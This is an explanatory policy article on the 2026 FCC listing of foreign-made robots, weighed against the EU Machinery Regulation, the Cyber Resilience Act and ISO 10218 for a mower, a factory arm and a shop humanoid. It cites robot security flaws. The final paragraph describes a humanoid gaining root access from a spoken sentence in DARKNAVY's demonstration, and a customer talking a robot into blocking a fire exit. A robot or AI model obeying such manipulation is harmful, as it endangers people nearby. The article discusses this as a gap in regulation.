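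The first approvals went to the Swedish company Husqvarna, for robotic mowers, and the Indian company ANSCER, for warehouse robots. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward*, they do not expire as long as the companies keep to their production plans and the products pass updated vetting. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more by late October, four of them for companies based in the United States. The American companies needed approval because the listing depends on where a robot and its parts come from, not on the owner's nationality.

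### The dispute over origin

The agencies' determination rests partly on three cases: the flaw that exposed thousands of household robots in early 2026, the UniPwn attack on Unitree robots, and an April 2025 report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs. The first two are good evidence that robots in use had serious flaws, but weaker evidence about foreign governments, because outside researchers found ordinary design mistakes. Only the possible backdoor bears on what a maker might do deliberately.

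Robots from the US companies SharkNinja, Aethon and Ghost Robotics have also had flaws that let strangers control them. Whether the listing covers these companies' future models depends on where they build them and what the parts cost.

The better argument for the listing is that a manufacturer that runs a robot's cloud service and signs its updates can change the robot's behaviour at any time, so passing a security test today is weak evidence that the robot will be safe next year. Robert Little, a robotics adviser interviewed in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), said the administration seems to believe that the Chinese government's authority over companies makes it pointless to ban them one at a time. Little also cited the data that some Unitree models send to China, although the reports that researchers decoded contained joint and battery readings. The Foundation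 for American Innovation, which supports the listing, argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment had become in networks.

If the danger is control by a foreign government, however, place of production is a poor test. The listing covers a Swedish mower, but a robot designed in China could escape it if its maker built it in the United States with enough US parts. The US Commerce Department's rule on connected cars instead depends on whether the technology has a link to China or Russia. That test is harder to administer, since ownership is easier to hide than a factory, but it is closer to the stated risk. The listing's conditional approval process partly makes up for its reliance on place of production, because applicants are asked where the robot's software comes from.

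The commercial motive is clear, and the foundation itself calls the result a protected market for American manufacturers. Evan Beard, head of the US robot maker Standard Bots, welcomed the decision and complained of subsidised foreign competition, though he has a commercial stake in the matter. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press (*US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026) that the listing shields US developers from price competition without materially slowing China's humanoid industry. Other analysts doubt that the listing will help US manufacturers. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that start-ups and researchers could lose cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He pointed to drones, where years of restrictions on Chinese products have not produced a competitive US maker for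 the mass market.

*FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the FCC order never names China, but Constantin and the Associated Press both treat China as the target. China's government has opposed related US measures. When the Pentagon put Unitree on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military, Beijing said it "firmly opposes" the claim.

The listing is likely to affect security slowly. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid makers had not yet entered the US market, so the rule mainly prevents future exposure. It allows patches for robots already sold but does nothing else about their flaws, and it doesn't require domestic makers to fix anything. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also refused to authorise devices that contain certain chips from companies on its list, wherever the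 devices were made. It has proposed that makers disclose the software and hardware components in their products, which would be closer to a security rule.

### A mower, a factory arm and a humanoid in a shop

| Rule | Household mower | Factory arm | Humanoid in a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | No, a consumer product | Yes | No, the public has access |
| Machinery Regulation (EU, from 20 January 2027) | Probably | Yes | Probably |
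| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, in full from 11 December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FCC listing (US, since 28 July 2026) | New foreign-produced models | No, stationary | New foreign-produced models |

The exclusions for ISO 10218 come from ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a summary of the standard's scope. The Machinery Regulation exempts many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums. Garden-machinery makers evidently expect it to apply to them, since their federation signed the request for postponement.

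The Yarbo mowers lacked a separate credential for each robot and a server that checked it. The Cyber Resilience Act would in effect have required both, because it demands access control and covers the maker's cloud. The Machinery Regulation would have required that a remote connection not endanger anyone, which concerns the blades and steering but not the camera. Since August 2025, EU rules for wireless products have also required internet-connected devices to protect personal data. In the United States, the listing could have kept out a new foreign model, but a mower built there with enough US parts could still have gone on sale with the same shared login.

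In 2017, an intruder could rewrite the safety settings of Universal Robots' factory arms over the network. The Machinery Regulation fits this case best because it requires makers to protect such settings and the machine to record changes to them. The risk assessment in ISO 10218 should have revealed the problem but might not have forced a particular solution. The main remedy for the flaw that Universal Robots announced in 2026 was an update, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to provide such updates. The FCC listing doesn't cover a stationary arm but would probably cover the same arm on a wheeled base. None of the new design rules applies automatically to arms already in use, but an EU company that changes an old arm so much that it needs new guards can become subject to a manufacturer's duties.

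A humanoid robot in a shop, such as Unitree's G1, lacked a Bluetooth key that strangers couldn't obtain and a cloud service that checked who owned the robot. The Cyber Resilience Act would have required both protections. The Machinery Regulation also requires that an emergency stop create no new dangers, which is hard to achieve in a machine that has to balance. The FCC listing would block new foreign-produced models, but a shop could still buy a model that the agency had already authorised.

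None of these rules clearly covers a customer who talks the humanoid into blocking the fire exit. If a spoken sentence gives the customer root access, as in DARKNAVY's demonstration, the Cyber Resilience Act would probably treat this as a flaw the maker has to fix. But if the robot just follows a request to stand in the doorway, its access controls have worked as designed, and the EU's requirements for AI in machinery may not apply until August 2028.
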